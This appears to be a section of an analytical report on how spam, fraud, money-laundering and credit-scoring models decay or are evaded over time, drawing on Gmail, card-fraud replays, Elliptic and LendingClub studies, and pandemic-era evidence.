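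Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman report that filters in public tests did about as well on new spam as on old spam, but that filters with recent training examples did much better than filters whose examples were even a few weeks old. Both findings can be true if spammers rotate between tricks without making their spam any harder to learn. The difficulty would then be keeping filters up to date. At Hotmail, some techniques worked well on years of stored mail, but spammers adapted within a week once the techniques were introduced.

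### Judging senders and links at Gmail

Hearn, who had spent about four and a half years on the Gmail abuse team, wrote in *Modern anti-spam and E2E crypto* (2014) that Gmail's first spam filter was SpamAssassin. Google soon replaced it with a system that judged mail mainly by its sender. *Sender Reputation in a Large Webmail Service* (Taylor, 2006) describes how that system scored sending domains whose identity it could verify.

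Hearn describes a sender's reputation score as a number from 0 to 100. If a sender's score is 70, Google considers about 30% of its mail spam. The score is a moving average of the filter's own decisions and users' reports, and the reports count for much more. *The War Against Spam* (Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen) explains that a very low score is enough to send a message to the spam folder.

A new sender has no reputation, so Gmail has to deliver some of the sender's mail to let users report whether it is spam. Spammers take advantage of this by sending as much as possible before their reputation score falls. Google's first system took hours to update its scores, so Google built one that updates them continuously. Hearn thinks even three minutes would be too slow. Public lists of spam servers had the same weakness. Most updated hourly, and some spammers bought enough bandwidth to send tens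 of millions of messages from one address within the hour.

Google later gave reputations to other features, including the websites that a message links to, and let a bad reputation spread between them. If a known bad link arrives from an unknown server, the server gets a bad reputation, and so do new links from that server. A spammer has to replace all of these features at once, because one reused feature can expose the rest.

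Graham predicted in 2003 that the contest between spammers and filters might come down to links, because a spammer has to lead customers to a shop. Hearn's account supports him. When Gmail blocked their links, spammers asked readers to piece the address together, but few did. Spammers then bought cheap web addresses in bulk until registrars cracked down. After that, they used blog sites and link shorteners, which had good reputations. Fastmail's *The endless battle against spam* also describes spammers trying to get around domain-based reputation systems.

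Spammers also sent mail from Gmail accounts, which had a good reputation. Google opened registration to everyone in 2006, and *Abuse at scale* (Hearn, 2012) reports that within months more than half of the mail leaving Gmail was spam. Google began screening registrations and requiring a phone number from suspicious accounts. The black-market price of a thousand accounts rose from about $25 to more than $100, which Hearn says made bulk spam from them unprofitable.

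In April 2010, many spammers switched to stealing existing accounts. Each day they tried more than a million passwords and got into over 100,000 accounts. Google responded with a model that scored the risk of each login, and Hearn says it had largely ended web hijacking on Gmail after two years. He gives its false positive rate as 0.1%. If that applies to the 2,000 to 3,000 web logins a second he mentions, the system would have stopped or questioned 170,000 to 260,000 honest logins a day, more than the number of hijacked accounts. Users could usually correct such a mistake by answering an extra question. *Lessons learned while protecting Gmail* (Bursztein, Lidzborski and Eranti, 2016) shows that thieves adapted to this as well, with fake login pages that also asked for the answers.

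Later filters took into account how recipients treat a sender's mail. Badsender (2019), an email-marketing company, says that opening, replying and forwarding help a sender's reputation, while complaints and deleting mail unread hurt it. It believed Gmail had begun to calculate a separate reputation for each recipient, which would bring large providers closer to the personal filters Graham wanted. Providers have also published a cutoff for complaints, which doesn't depend on a message's wording. According to Word to the Wise's *Gmail says your unsubscribe "Needs work"*, they told senders to keep complaints below 0.3%. They planned to enforce this from February 2024 but later postponed it.

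### False reports

Spammers can mislead a filter that learns from its users by opening accounts and marking their own mail "not spam", and Hearn says that they did. Suppose 1,000 real people report a sender's mail as spam, but the spammer also sends it to 9,000 accounts he controls and marks every copy "not spam". A simple average then gives the sender a reputation of 90. At $100 per thousand, the accounts would cost him $900. Making accounts more expensive therefore also protects the labels the filter learns from.

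Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, reports at least four large attempts to do this to Gmail between late November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein, who led Google's anti-abuse research, attributes such campaigns to some of the most advanced spammer groups, but doesn't say how much spam got through as a result. He recommends three precautions:

- Limit how much any user or small group can contribute to the training data.
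- Run the new filter alongside the old one on the same mail and compare their decisions.
- Test every new filter on a fixed set of known attacks and normal messages before using it.

These campaigns differ from the attack that Nelson and colleagues tested, in which spam full of ordinary words makes a filter block good mail. Mason (2008) said in *interesting paper*, a mailing-list post about that experiment, that he had not seen spammers use such attacks. This makes sense, because most spammers want to deliver mail and gain little from making a filter useless. But false reports can also harm competitors, and Bursztein warns against penalizing anyone based on reports alone.

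A spam filter can learn from wrong labels even when users report honestly. Taylor and colleagues explain that users correct only mistakes, so the filter has to assume a label for every message they don't correct. If fewer than half of the recipients report a new kind of spam and the filter treats the remaining copies as good, most of its examples of that spam will have the wrong label. A bank that counts undisputed payments as good has the same problem.

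### Why content filters survived

Spam filters that analyze the content of messages have lasted, although Fawcett expected spammers to find a way around every new filter, and Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman wondered whether a message's wording was too easy to disguise. In 2018, Gmail still used two such filters, a large linear model and a neural network, along with sender reputation and other systems.

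Better thresholds explain little of this. A cutoff can't catch spam that scores close to zero, and these accounts report no major improvement from a new cutoff. Retraining clearly mattered, because filters quickly fell behind without recent examples. Additional signals probably mattered at least as much. Graham's filter caught 99.5% of spam, compared with 92% for an earlier Bayesian filter. He thought the most important difference was that his filter read the message headers, which contain technical details about the sender. But the earlier filter was also trained on only 160 spam messages, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the headers. The providers changed their data, models and signals at the same time, and their accounts don't show how much spam would get through without each change.

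Spammers could still fake the additional signals. When Microsoft introduced a way to verify sending domains, spammers initially used it more than legitimate senders did. Signals helped most when faking them cost spammers money or lost them customers, as with accounts and links. Secrecy also helped. Gmail doesn't show users its spam scores or sort the spam folder by them, because spammers could use that information to test their messages.

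Spammers kept sending spam despite the filters. Spam grew from about 10% of all email in 1998 to as much as 80% in 2007, though little of it reached users. Graham had hoped that good filters would make spam unprofitable, much as Stucchio's fraud detector drove fraudsters away. But sending another million messages costs a spammer very little, whereas a card fraudster may lose a card with every refusal.

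The record contains much less information about good mail that filters block. Taylor and colleagues argue that users' rare visits to the spam folder demonstrate high precision, but they also say that an important message could sit there unnoticed because many users hardly ever look. Graham had warned in 2002 that better filters make this problem worse, because people stop checking the mail the filters catch.

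### Spam written by language models

Deliberate misspelling remained a problem much longer than Graham's early results suggested. Google's RETVec, released in 2023, converts text into numbers in a way that lets a classifier recognize words despite typing errors, inserted characters and look-alike letters.

Spammers can use language models to avoid suspicious words altogether. In 2003, Graham thought spam software could misspell words or add new ones, but not rewrite a sales pitch in neutral language: "It would take AI to do that." He expected the effort of rewriting to put many spammers out of business. A language model can now rewrite a pitch for almost nothing and can write a different version for every recipient, which also makes new messages harder to match with known spam.

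A fair test of whether machine writing helps spam get past filters would send machine-written and ordinary spam from equally trusted accounts and compare what share of each reaches the inbox. If filters rely mostly on sender and link reputations, the difference should be small. A high share of machine-written messages among all spam would not prove that machine writing helps, because filters might catch those messages just as often.

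Language models may help email fraud more than they help email advertising. A fraudulent message sent from a friend's hijacked account comes from a sender with a good reputation, and if it asks for a reply and contains no link, there is no bad website for a filter to detect. The filter then has to rely mostly on the wording, which a language model can make sound like the friend's.

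## Field evidence of drift and evasion in fraud and platform abuse

Banks and lenders learn of their mistakes slowly, so researchers often study decay by replaying old records. They run a model in time order on payments or loans whose outcomes are now known, using only the labels the operator would have had on each day. The cleanest test of an outdated threshold would freeze both the model and the cutoff and count the errors month by month. Researchers usually do only part of this, so what a replay can show depends on what they held fixed.

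### Card fraud with late labels

In *Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information*, Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2015) replayed 21.8 million payments by European cardholders from September 2013 to January 2014, and another 7.6 million from August to October 2014. About 0.2% were fraudulent. The model ranked each day's payments and sent the 100 riskiest to investigators, who returned correct labels at once. All other labels arrived after seven days, when any undisputed payment counted as legitimate.

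In this replay, the researchers retrained the model every day and set the cutoff at the score of the hundredth payment on the list, so neither was fixed. They compared two ways of using the investigators' labels and the delayed labels. When one model learned from both kinds together, 56% of the alerts in the first period were frauds. When they trained a separate model on each kind and averaged the two models, the figure rose to 70%. Even then, the alerts covered fewer than a quarter of the roughly 300 frauds a day.

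Precision fell noticeably in December, which the researchers attribute to Christmas shopping. To create sharper changes, they joined a month from 2013 to a month from 2014. The table shows the share of alerts that were actual fraud before and after each join.

| Months joined | Delayed labels only: before | After | Both models averaged: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2013, August 2014 | 29% | 54% | 60% | 71% |
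| October 2013, September 2014 | 76% | 37% | 79% | 59% |
| November 2013, August 2014 | 62% | 52% | 77% | 68% |

In the second row, the model with only delayed labels lost half its precision. It got no labels from the new month for a week and took about three weeks to replace all its old training data. The investigators' labels, though only 100 a day, roughly halved the loss.

Precision rose in the first row, so the changes here can't all be read as decay. With a fixed number of alerts, precision depends heavily on how much fraud there is to find. *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, a later study by the same group (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues), found that precision peaked in February 2015, the month with the most fraudulent cards, and was low in October 2014, the month with the fewest. The group therefore also divides precision by the best value possible that day. If investigators check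 100 cards and only 50 cards in the whole stream are fraudulent, finding 40 of them counts as 80%, not 40%.

The later study used more than 75 million online payments and did include a frozen model, trained once on a few days of payments and never updated. The researchers compared it with models retrained daily over ten months and 54 million payments. They show the result only as a graph and give no average loss. They describe the graph as showing that the frozen model did better than the retrained one, but this is probably a misprint, since they then treat the result as confirmation of drift.

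Across ten more pairs of joined months, the share of checked cards that were fraudulent fell after the join by 12.5% for the model with only delayed labels and by 7.7% for the averaged model. Both models kept learning throughout, so these figures measure how much fresh labels help more than how much a system deteriorates when left alone.

Investigators see only the payments that the model flags, so the payments they label are not a random sample. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tried to correct for this with importance weighting, but their alerts became less precise. The correction gave the least weight to the riskiest payments because those were the most likely to reach an investigator, yet they were also the most useful for training the model.

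### Differences that come and go with the calendar

A model can perform differently from one day to the next without getting steadily worse. Lucas, Portier and colleagues (2019), in *Dataset shift quantification for credit card fraud detection*, measured how much Belgian cardholders' payments in shops differed between ordinary days from March to May 2015. For every pair of the 92 days, they trained a classifier on 20,000 payments from each day and tested whether it could tell which of the two days other payments came from. They considered two days similar if the classifier couldn't tell their payments apart.

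The days fell into four groups that nearly matched the Belgian calendar:

- ordinary working days
- Saturdays and most Fridays
- Sundays and public holidays
- weekdays in the school holidays

This is covariate shift, and it mostly reverses by Monday. An operator who compares Sunday's scores with Thursday's may get an alarm only because shops were closed on Sunday.

Knowing the type of day barely helped to detect fraud. The researchers trained a model on one week, skipped a week to allow for label delay, and tested it on the next. Adding the day type raised the average area under the precision-recall curve from 0.199 to 0.204, but lowered the area in two of the five test weeks. One reason may be the short training period. For both test weeks in the school holidays, the training week contained no school-holiday weekdays, so the model had no examples of that day type to learn from. The result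 might have been different with a year of data.

Results differed far more between test weeks than between the two versions of the model. Without the extra feature, the area under the curve ranged from 0.131 to 0.288 over five weeks. With swings that large, an operator would need many weeks of labels to distinguish gradual decay from ordinary variation. Lucas and colleagues didn't test a fixed cutoff, so they give no estimate of how much calendar-related changes cost a bank.

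### A cutoff compared with the best one in hindsight

Cryptocurrency exchanges also use scores and cutoffs to screen transfers for money laundering. Bhatt and Sharma (2026), in *Algorithmic Compliance and Regulatory Loss in Digital Assets*, asked how much worse a cutoff chosen on past transfers performs than the best possible one. They used a public dataset of 46,564 Bitcoin transactions that the analytics firm Elliptic had labeled as licit or illicit. The data cover 49 time steps, and the illicit share fell from 14.3% in the first ten to 5.3% in the last nine.

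At each step, they trained a logistic regression on the previous ten steps and chose the cutoff that minimized this loss on the training data:

loss = *C*<sub>FN</sub> × missed illicit transactions + *C*<sub>FP</sub> × false alarms

The analysis assigned a penalty of 1 to a false alarm and 10 or 25 to a missed illicit transaction. It applied the cutoff to the next step, then found the cutoff that would have given the lowest total penalty there.

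| Cost of a missed transaction | Average loss, chosen cutoff | Average loss, best cutoff in hindsight | Ratio of the averages | Average of each step's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 202 | 134 | 1.51 | 1.97 |
| 25 | 360 | 205 | 1.75 | 2.23 |

The claim that losses are about double the best attainable comes from the last column, which gives every step equal weight, however little money was at stake. Suppose the loss is 30 in one step where the best attainable was 10, and 250 in another where it was 200. The average ratio is then 2.1, although the total loss is only a third higher than the best attainable. For an operator who cares about total loss, the relevant figures are 1.51 and 1.75.

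Even those figures probably overstate the damage from drift. The hindsight cutoff is chosen using the labels of the same transactions it is tested on, and each of the last nine steps has only about 530 labeled transactions, about 28 of them illicit. The best cutoff for such a small batch partly reflects chance variation, so it would beat a cutoff chosen beforehand even if nothing had changed.

Apart from any change over time, the cutoff was also at a disadvantage because Bhatt and Sharma chose it on the same transactions that the model had learned from, where scores look more reliable than they are on new cases. When they replaced logistic regression with XGBoost, a more flexible method, the average loss at the lower cost ratio fell from 202 to 114, but the average ratio of the loss to the hindsight loss rose from 1.97 to 3.67. At the higher cost ratio, it reached 7.58. They take this as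 a sign that a fixed cutoff can hurt better models more, in proportion. The same result would also be expected if XGBoost had nearly memorized its training data. Choosing the cutoff on recent transactions that the model hadn't seen would have helped separate the two explanations.

They attempted a repair by resetting only the cutoff on the latest few steps:

| Cutoff chosen on | Average loss, missed transaction costs 10 | Average loss, missed transaction costs 25 |
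|---|---|---|
| All ten training steps | 202 | 360 |
| Last 7 steps | 202 | 369 |
| Last 5 steps | 197 | 382 |
| Last 3 steps | 198 | 372 |
| Last 2 steps | 222 | 443 |

Resetting the cutoff more aggressively worsened the results, because two steps contain too few illicit transactions to choose a good cutoff. The model had also been trained on the recent steps, so this was not a favorable test of recalibration.

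Bhatt and Sharma's results suggest that both the model and the cutoff got worse, although they put more of the blame on the cutoff. When they trained on the first 34 steps and tested on the last 15, the area under the ROC curve was 0.89, compared with 0.97 when they mixed all the steps at random. This area is the chance that a random illicit transaction scores above a random licit one. The share of illicit transactions among the top 1% of scores fell from 82% to 43%. Part of that drop follows from the lower base rate, but the ROC area doesn't depend on the base rate, so the ranking had also deteriorated, and no new cutoff could restore it.

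The scores seem to have been miscalibrated from the start. If the probabilities had been accurate, the costs alone would have determined the cutoff, at 1/11 (0.09) for the lower cost ratio and 1/26 (0.04) for the higher one. The cutoffs that worked best on the training data averaged 0.20 and 0.085, about twice as high, which suggests that the model overstated the risk of transactions near the cutoff.

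The paper is also inconsistent. It counts 48 test steps, although a ten-step history leaves at most 39. According to the main text, the loss ratio was higher when illicit transactions were rare, but in the appendix the ratio averages 1.6 for the steps with the lowest illicit share and 2.1 for those with the highest. The finding that a recent cutoff can lead to much higher losses than the best one is plausible, but I would not base a budget on the exact multiple.

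### Ranking that lasts while the probabilities move

In *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026) trained three kinds of model on 134,804 loans that the online lender LendingClub made in 2013, then tested the models unchanged on 293,057 loans from 2016. They fixed their tests and limits before looking at the results.

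The models ranked loans weakly, but no worse in 2016 than in 2013. The area under the ROC curve was between 0.61 and 0.65 on held-out loans from 2013 and between 0.62 and 0.66 on loans from 2016. New models trained on 2016 loans increased the area by less than 0.02, so retraining would have improved the ranking little.

The models' predicted probabilities of default were less reliable for later loans. The default rate rose from 15.6% among the 2013 loans to 23.3% among the 2016 loans, and the models' calibration error on the later loans was 0.07 to 0.08. Shoeibi and colleagues reduced this error to between 0.005 and 0.03 by multiplying all the predicted odds of default by the same factor, much as in the base-rate correction for label shift. However, they set the factor using the true default rate of the 2016 loans, which a lender would not have known in time to use it.

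They didn't test a cutoff, but the base-rate formula gives an idea of the effect on one. The change in default rate multiplies the odds by 1.64. Suppose a lender approves applicants with a predicted default risk of up to 10%. An applicant at that limit in 2016 would have a true risk of about 15%, so the lender would have to lower the cutoff to about 6% to keep the true limit at 10%.

It is unclear, though, whether borrowers had become riskier. The dataset includes only loans whose outcome was settled, and a loan that defaults is often settled long before one repaid on schedule. Suppose that 16 of 100 loans default early and the other 84 are good. If 30 of the good loans are still running when the data is compiled, they drop out, and the default rate appears to be 16 in 70, or 23%. That would produce roughly the rise seen here with no change in borrowers. Shoeibi and colleagues identify this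 problem and say that it can't be resolved with this data, which lacks both the length of each loan and the date its outcome was recorded.

They also checked how large a change their tests could detect by altering the labels of some 2016 loans according to a fixed rule. Changing 1.5% or 4.6% of the labels produced no clear response, and changing 9.2% produced one with only one of the three kinds of model. The tests could therefore have missed a smaller concept shift in the real data.

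Such a replay can be run on fraud with the *Bank Account Fraud* data, which Jesus and colleagues released in 2022 with their paper *Turning the Tables*. The data consist of six synthetic datasets of a million account applications each, modeled on real applications to a bank over eight months. Fraud is somewhat more common in the later months. In one dataset, the gap between two applicant groups' fraud rates is wider in the training months than later. In another, fraud in one group is easier to recognize in the training months than later. Because the applications are artificial, the data are better suited to comparing methods than to measuring how fast a real bank's cutoff goes out of date.

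### Fraudsters in a replay cannot respond

The fraudsters in these records were trying to evade the system the company ran at the time, not the model that researchers later replayed. If a bank left one model unchanged for ten months, fraudsters could learn what it approves, so the bank's losses would probably be higher than in the replay. Bhatt and Sharma acknowledge that they don't model such responses.

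The records also omit most of the failed attempts that precede a successful fraud. In the system that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe, simple rules block the most obvious frauds before authorization, and the model receives only the payments that pass. If the rules block a fraudster's first ten attempts and pass the eleventh, the model's data include only the eleventh. To study how fraudsters probe the system, a researcher would also need the ten blocked attempts, linked to the same person.

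Operators report that fraudsters adapt. According to Dal Pozzolo and colleagues, investigators regularly write new rules against new kinds of attack and remove rules that cause too many false alarms. The company that supplied the researchers' data kept its rules confidential, so they invented an example of one.

*Facebook Immune System* (Stein, Chen and Mangla, 2011) describes a cycle in which attackers launch an attack, Facebook detects it and deploys a defense, and the attackers change the attack until it works again. Facebook wants to detect attacks quickly and make them take as long as possible to change, while the attackers want to delay detection and adapt quickly.

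This is why the paper recommends obscuring responses. If Facebook blocked a spam message immediately, the spammer would know to try another version. If the response is delayed or hard to notice, the spammer wastes time on an attack that no longer works. Attackers also keep test accounts to check whether their messages still arrive, so misleading those accounts slows the attackers further. One drawback is that honest users also find it harder to learn that the system has made a mistake.

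Ten years later, Facebook was relying more on information that attackers can't easily change. *Deep Entity Classification* (Xu et al., 2021) describes a system that classifies an account by the properties and behavior of the accounts around it, such as its friends and their friends. A spammer can rewrite a profile in seconds but can't easily give a thousand fake accounts ordinary friends. Facebook, evaluating its own system, estimated that it reduced the number of abusive accounts by 27% beyond what its other defenses had already caught. This implies that many accounts had been getting past the older defenses, but it doesn't show how many had done so by learning where a threshold lay.

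### Card testing

Card thieves often buy numbers in bulk without knowing which cards still work. They make a small purchase or donation with each one, keep the cards that go through, and use or sell them later. The thief is mainly learning about the card, though the payments look like attempts to probe the fraud model. A refusal may mean the owner has canceled the card, the security code is wrong, the account is empty or the fraud model blocked the payment. If the bank gives the same answer in every case, a thief can't easily tell what the model's cutoff is.

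An approval reveals more than a decline, because it shows that the card works and that the model let the payment pass. A thief who runs thousands of tests will notice if payments at one shop or for one amount succeed much more often than others. Card testing can therefore become a search for the threshold, even if nobody planned it.

Card testing can also sharply raise the base rate of fraud at one shop while changing the bank's overall rate much less. Suppose a charity's website normally receives 10,000 payments a day, 20 of them fraudulent, and thieves add 5,000 test payments. Fraud there jumps from 0.2% to about a third of all payments. For the bank in the running example, which handles a million payments a day, fraud rises from 1% to 1.5%. During the attack, a cutoff that suits the bank's average would be far too lenient at the charity. The number of attempts per device or per minute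 is a better warning sign than the score of any single payment, because each test is small and looks ordinary.

### Payments just below a known limit

Some thresholds are public. American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, and splitting a deposit to avoid the report is itself a crime, called structuring. In the European Union, a payment provider may skip the extra authentication step for online payments of up to €30. Because thieves could make many small payments, the rules require the provider to authenticate the customer again after five such payments or a total of €100, depending on which limit it uses.

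If people avoid a limit, payments should pile up just below it and thin out just above. Economists call this *bunching*. To measure it, a researcher estimates how many payments each range of amounts would contain without the limit, usually from the counts in ranges further from the limit, and compares that with the actual count. If the limit is €30, the estimate for €29 to €30 is 1,000 payments and the actual count is 1,400, the excess is 400.

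Payments can bunch just below a €30 authentication limit without any fraud, because shops often set prices such as €29.99 and honest customers may also prefer to avoid the authentication step. A change in the limit gives a better test. If a regulator raised it to €50 and the bunching moved to just below €50, pricing habits could hardly explain the move. To show that fraudsters were responsible, a researcher would also need to check whether fraud was more common among the bunched payments than among slightly smaller ones.

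The Elliptic transactions and the LendingClub loans can't be used to run a similar test for hidden scores because they contain outcomes but not the scores and cutoffs that a company used to make its decisions. A bank could run the test internally by checking whether an excess of frauds just below its blocking cutoff moves when the bank changes the cutoff, although perfectly disguised frauds would not appear in that excess.

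People who deposit $9,900 in cash to stay under the $10,000 reporting limit can learn that limit from the law, so their behavior doesn't prove that fraudsters can find hidden thresholds. The evidence that fraudsters do so comes largely from operators' accounts, laboratory experiments and the record of spam. Avoidance of either kind of threshold makes the recorded cases less representative of what people would do without it.

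### AI-assisted fraud

Generative AI makes it easier to make false cases look genuine. In November 2024, the US Treasury's financial crimes unit, FinCEN, warned that banks were reporting more suspected use of deepfakes, especially false identity documents intended to get past identity checks. Europol's *EU Serious and Organised Crime Threat Assessment* of March 2025 describes online fraud as increasingly driven by AI-powered social engineering, in which criminals manipulate people into handing over money or information.

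These are official assessments, not measurements of how many frauds pass a particular filter. Reports of deepfakes may also rise because banks have started looking for them, and FinCEN's alert asked banks to mention them explicitly. To find out whether AI helps fraudsters get past a threshold, a bank would have to compare the approval rates of AI-assisted and ordinary frauds. To do that, it would have to identify the successful frauds afterwards.

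The two warnings concern different weaknesses. A criminal uses a forged document to get past the check on new customers, and a bank can respond with a better check. In a scam, the criminal persuades a real customer to send the money. The payment comes from the customer's usual phone, in the usual place, with the right password, so a model designed to detect stolen cards may give it a low score even if nobody has probed the cutoff.

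## Fraud and credit models in the 2020 pandemic

The lockdowns of spring 2020 were close to a natural experiment on outdated thresholds, because shopping, work and borrowing changed within weeks for reasons unrelated to where banks had set their cutoffs. But fraud, bank staffing and the rules for reporting missed loan payments changed in the same weeks, so it is hard to trace a model's errors to any one cause.

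### Payments that no longer matched a customer's history

US online sales rose from $160.4 billion in the first quarter of 2020 to $211.5 billion in the second, even as total retail sales fell by 3.9%, according to eMarketer's *US Ecommerce Sales Grew by Nearly a Third in Q2* (2020). The online share of retail sales had taken two decades to grow from 0.6% to about 11%, then gained nearly 5 percentage points in three months. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Census Bureau Provides Data on Fast-Growing Retail E-Commerce Sales* (2020) reports a share of 16.1% for the second quarter. Unlike a December rush, the shift lasted. Figures in the Bureau's *Quarterly Retail E-Commerce Sales* (2026) work out to a share of 17.9% for the third quarter of 2026, though the Bureau has since revised its estimates, so the two shares aren't strictly comparable.

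Fraud models that compare each payment with the customer's own past purchases become less reliable when shopping habits change. Banks generally use about 90 days of purchase history. In PYMNTS's *How FIs Adapt Fraud Detection During Times Of Behavioral Upheaval*, Carlos Mejia of Pacific National Bank in Florida said that 90-day histories were producing false positives because many customers had moved from shops to websites. His bank switched to 30-day histories when the stay-at-home orders began.

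This is concept shift, as in the parcel locker example. A first purchase from an unfamiliar website used to be a warning sign, but then many honest customers started making such purchases. A shorter payment history drops old habits sooner, but it contains fewer payments, so a single unnoticed fraud distorts it more. The bank also asked customers to confirm or reject suspicious payments, which kept frauds out of their histories. When shops reopened, habits changed again, and Mejia recommended building new profiles from the latest 30 days.

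Mejia doesn't say how many false positives the old histories caused or how many the new ones prevented. Other industry accounts are similar. Central Banking's *Covid-19 frazzles AI fraud systems* reports that banks were seeing a sharp rise in fraud while their detection systems struggled and produced false positives. An interviewee told The Paypers, a payments news site, that tools relying only on machine learning couldn't learn fast enough and left some merchants with many false positives.

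The interview also describes how disputed payments could corrupt the fraud labels. Customers who didn't want vouchers for canceled flights could dispute the original payment with their card issuer to get a refund. If a bank labeled all such disputes as fraud, it would train its next model to treat honest customers' ordinary airline ticket purchases as fraudulent.

### A vendor's claim that its models held

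By contrast, Feedzai, which sells fraud detection models, reported almost three months into the crisis that it hadn't needed to change any thresholds. It said that alert rates had stayed flat and that its models detected as much fraud as before. It argued that lockdown spending was mostly familiar behavior in smaller amounts. Some people had always bought large amounts of groceries, for example, so the models had already learned that this was normal.

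The company had an interest in this conclusion, and its post gives no false positive rate. Three months is also early to judge detection, because some of the latest frauds wouldn't yet have led to a chargeback. Still, Feedzai's claim and the banks' complaints could both be true. Feedzai also reported that the number of payments fell while the level of fraud didn't change. The table applies this to the running example, with 40% fewer payments and the same number of frauds. In the last column, 5% of the good payments come from customers with new habits, and the system is ten times as likely to block those payments.

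| | Usual day | Fewer payments | Fewer payments and new habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| All payments | 1,000,000 | 600,000 | 600,000 |
| Frauds blocked | 8,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Good payments blocked | 990 | 590 | 856 |
| Total blocked | 8,990 | 8,590 | 8,856 |
| Precision | 89% | 93% | 90% |
| Share of good payments blocked | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.145% |

In the last column, the system blocks almost the same number of payments as on a usual day, catches as many frauds, and has slightly higher precision. But it is 45% more likely to block an honest payment. Customers with new habits make 5% of the honest payments but suffer about a third of the wrongful blocks. A vendor watching total alerts would not notice the problem, even though a bank's call center might be very busy.

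Feedzai's chief executive, Nuno Sebastião, repeated the claim about thresholds. But he also thought that fraud alerts had probably risen sharply at financial institutions in general, and that some institutions may have let more payments through without review.

In November 2020, *Feedzai's Financial Crime Report* stated that the pandemic had increased the fraud rate by 60%. The rate can rise that much without any additional fraud if payments fall by 37.5%. Either way, the best cutoffs change. If fraud in the running example rose from 1% to 1.6% of payments and nothing else changed, the upper cutoff should fall from 0.90 to about 0.85, and the lower one from 0.01 to about 0.006. An operator who left the thresholds alone in 2020 may therefore have had the wrong ones, even if the model ranked payments as well as before.

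### Relief loans with little screening

Governments also introduced emergency loans that banks had to pay out quickly. *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science* (Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew, 2020) describes the UK's Bounce Back Loans. The government guaranteed 100% of each loan, and businesses applied through a streamlined process that did not assess their creditworthiness. Some UK banks used machine learning to handle the large number of applications for guaranteed loans.

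Easily obtained money is likely to attract fraud, so a model trained on ordinary loan applications may face a much higher fraud rate in relief applications. Suppose that 1% of ordinary applications are fraudulent, compared with 10% of relief applications. A relief application that the model scores at 0.01 then has a 10% chance of being fraudulent after the base-rate correction. This correction assumes pure label shift, which is doubtful for a new kind of loan with a simpler form. Bholat and colleagues don't estimate how many of the loans were fraudulent.

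The guarantee also changes which cutoff is best for the bank. In the cost calculation for payments, the lower cutoff was *r*/*M*, the cost of a review divided by the cost of a missed fraud. If the government covers the whole loss, *M* is the full amount of the loan for taxpayers but close to zero for the bank, so no application is suspicious enough to justify the cost of a review for the bank. The bank may still have legal duties to check for fraud, but its own losses no longer give it a reason to be strict.

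### The Bank of England's survey

The broadest evidence on how models performed comes from an August 2020 survey of banks, reported in the Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (2021). The survey covered 17 UK banks and nine foreign banks operating in the UK, which together held about 88% of UK bank assets. Nine of the 26 banks (about 35%) said the pandemic had harmed the performance of their machine learning models.

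The Bank of England supervises these firms and had no product to sell, but its survey doesn't measure how much the pandemic harmed their models. Banks could only describe an effect as small or large. A bank with one faulty marketing model would count the same as one whose credit models had all failed. The published figure also combines fraud and credit models with models for every other use.

The pandemic may also have harmed the models of the other 65%. By August, lenders had seen the first effects on payments, but they couldn't yet know how many borrowers with paused loans would eventually default. Bholat and colleagues think large economic changes, such as rising unemployment and mortgage forbearance, probably caused the reported harm. These changes also forced banks to recalibrate traditional models, so the problem wasn't specific to machine learning. The Bank concluded that such models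 need more continuous monitoring.

### Credit scores that rose during a recession

US unemployment reached 14.8% in April 2020, yet credit scores went up. Unlike with fraud scores, a higher credit score means a safer customer. The Federal Reserve's researchers used the Equifax Risk Score, which predicts whether a borrower will fall at least 90 days behind on a payment within two years. Payment history is one of the main inputs to such scores, and in 2020 Congress changed how lenders had to record it.

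The CARES Act, the March 2020 relief law, let people with federally backed mortgages pause their payments for up to a year, an arrangement called forbearance. The government also automatically paused payments on the student loans it held. Lenders can normally report a loan in forbearance as past due, but the Act required them to report it as current (Goodman, Li and colleagues, 2021, *Developments in the Credit Score Distribution over 2020*). A borrower who had lost her job and stopped paying her mortgage could therefore have the same payment record as one who paid on time every month.

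Liberty Street Economics' *What's Next for Forborne Borrowers?* (2021), by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, measured how credit scores changed over the following year. The average score rose by 14 points among mortgage borrowers who had taken forbearance and by 7 points among those who hadn't. Among subprime mortgage borrowers, with scores below 620, the average rise was 57 points.

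Suppose a lender approves applicants with scores of at least 620. With the average rise of 57 points, a borrower who scored 580 before the pandemic would score 637 a year later and pass, possibly without having made a mortgage payment in months. The forbearance rule may not explain the whole rise, because people with unusually low scores often recover somewhat in any year.

Some borrowers' credit records also improved during the pause. According to Insurance Journal's *Fed Warns Credit Scores ‘May Lose Some Power’ After Covid* (2021), about 8% of borrowers were already behind on their mortgages when they entered forbearance, and lenders then reported the vast majority of them as current.

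Lenders don't seem to have trusted the higher scores completely. Goodman and colleagues found that borrowing stayed fairly flat among the people whose scores rose most, and that lenders approved a smaller share of their applications than before. These people also applied for credit less often, so weaker demand explains part of the flat borrowing. But a lender that kept its old cutoff and relied on the score alone would have approved some applicants it used to refuse.

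### Paused loans or lower card balances

Researchers within the Federal Reserve System disagreed about why scores had risen. Goodman and colleagues, at the Federal Reserve Board, mainly credited forbearance. Scores rose soon after the relief measures began, and rose most among the lowest scorers. Among borrowers in the bottom quarter, delinquency fell on every type of debt, but most on mortgages and student loans, for which the law required forbearance. Goodman and colleagues also mentioned income support and lower spending, but didn't calculate how much each factor contributed.

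In *Credit Scores Since the COVID-19 Outbreak*, Kowalik, Liu and Wang (2021) at the Boston Fed tried to explain why credit scores rose early in the pandemic. The average household's score had been flat at about 712, then rose 7 points between March and September 2020. It rose 16 points at the 5th percentile but only 3 at the 75th. The most important factor they found was credit card utilization, the share of the card limit that a household has used. A 10-point drop in utilization was associated with a 9-point rise in the score. They estimate that lower utilization explains about 30% of the rise for the lowest-scoring tenth of households and 40% to 45% for the rest.

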